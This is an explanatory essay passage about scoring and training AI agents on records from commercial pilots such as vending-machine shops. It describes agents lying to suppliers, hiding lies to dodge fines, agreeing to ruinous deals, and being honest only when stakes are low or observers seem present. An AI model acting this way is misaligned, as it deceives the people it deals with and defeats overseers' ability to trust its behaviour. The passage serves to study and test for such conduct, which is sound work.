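A fine deters misconduct only if the agent loses more to fines, on average, than it gains from the misconduct. If a lie to a supplier earns $35 and the operator catches one lie in ten, a $100 fine costs the agent $10 per lie on average, so lying still gains it $25. The fine would have to exceed $350. Even then, training would reward both honesty and better-hidden lies, because either one avoids the fine. It is safer to score honesty where the operator already knows the truth. In a simulation, the operator can compare every price the agent quotes with the one it received, and the agent can't distort that comparison by writing misleading notes.

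Records from pilots with approval gates also leave out the losses that people prevented. The agent that agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 lost nothing, because a person refused to place the order. A score based on actual losses would count that decision as harmless, and a model trained on many such records could learn that agreeing to bad deals is safe. Engineers should score the decision as if nobody had stopped it. They should also count harm to outsiders, since the shop loses no money when an email wastes a stranger's time. Customer satisfaction is no substitute for this score, because the customers who bought everything for $1 at Happy Hour were presumably pleased with deals that were bad for the shop.

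Even if these records are scored properly, most of them involve small sums. A model trained to be honest about $20 orders might become honest in general, or it might learn to be honest only when little is at stake or when the setting resembles a pilot that researchers are watching. Its behavior in a snack shop would be the same either way. To make general honesty more likely, engineers can train the model on simulations of the same dilemma at $20, $2,000 and $200,000, and vary whether anyone appears to be checking. They should keep some amounts and settings out of training and use them for testing. If the model never lies about small orders but lies in 2% of the large ones, the training has taught it to behave well only when the stakes are low.

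Engineers would also need the consent of the people in the records to train a later agent on those records. Agreeing to order snacks from an agent, or to work for one, does not cover that use. Andon Labs' vending machines recorded conversations with more than 500 users, and Luna's records include an employee's lateness and dismissal.

A model trained on pilot records is a new model, so its count of clean transactions restarts at zero. It may also have memorised the tricks and the right answers from those pilots. A good score on the same tests would then be weak evidence of restraint, and the owner would need to test the model with new attacks and temptations before letting it spend any money on its own.
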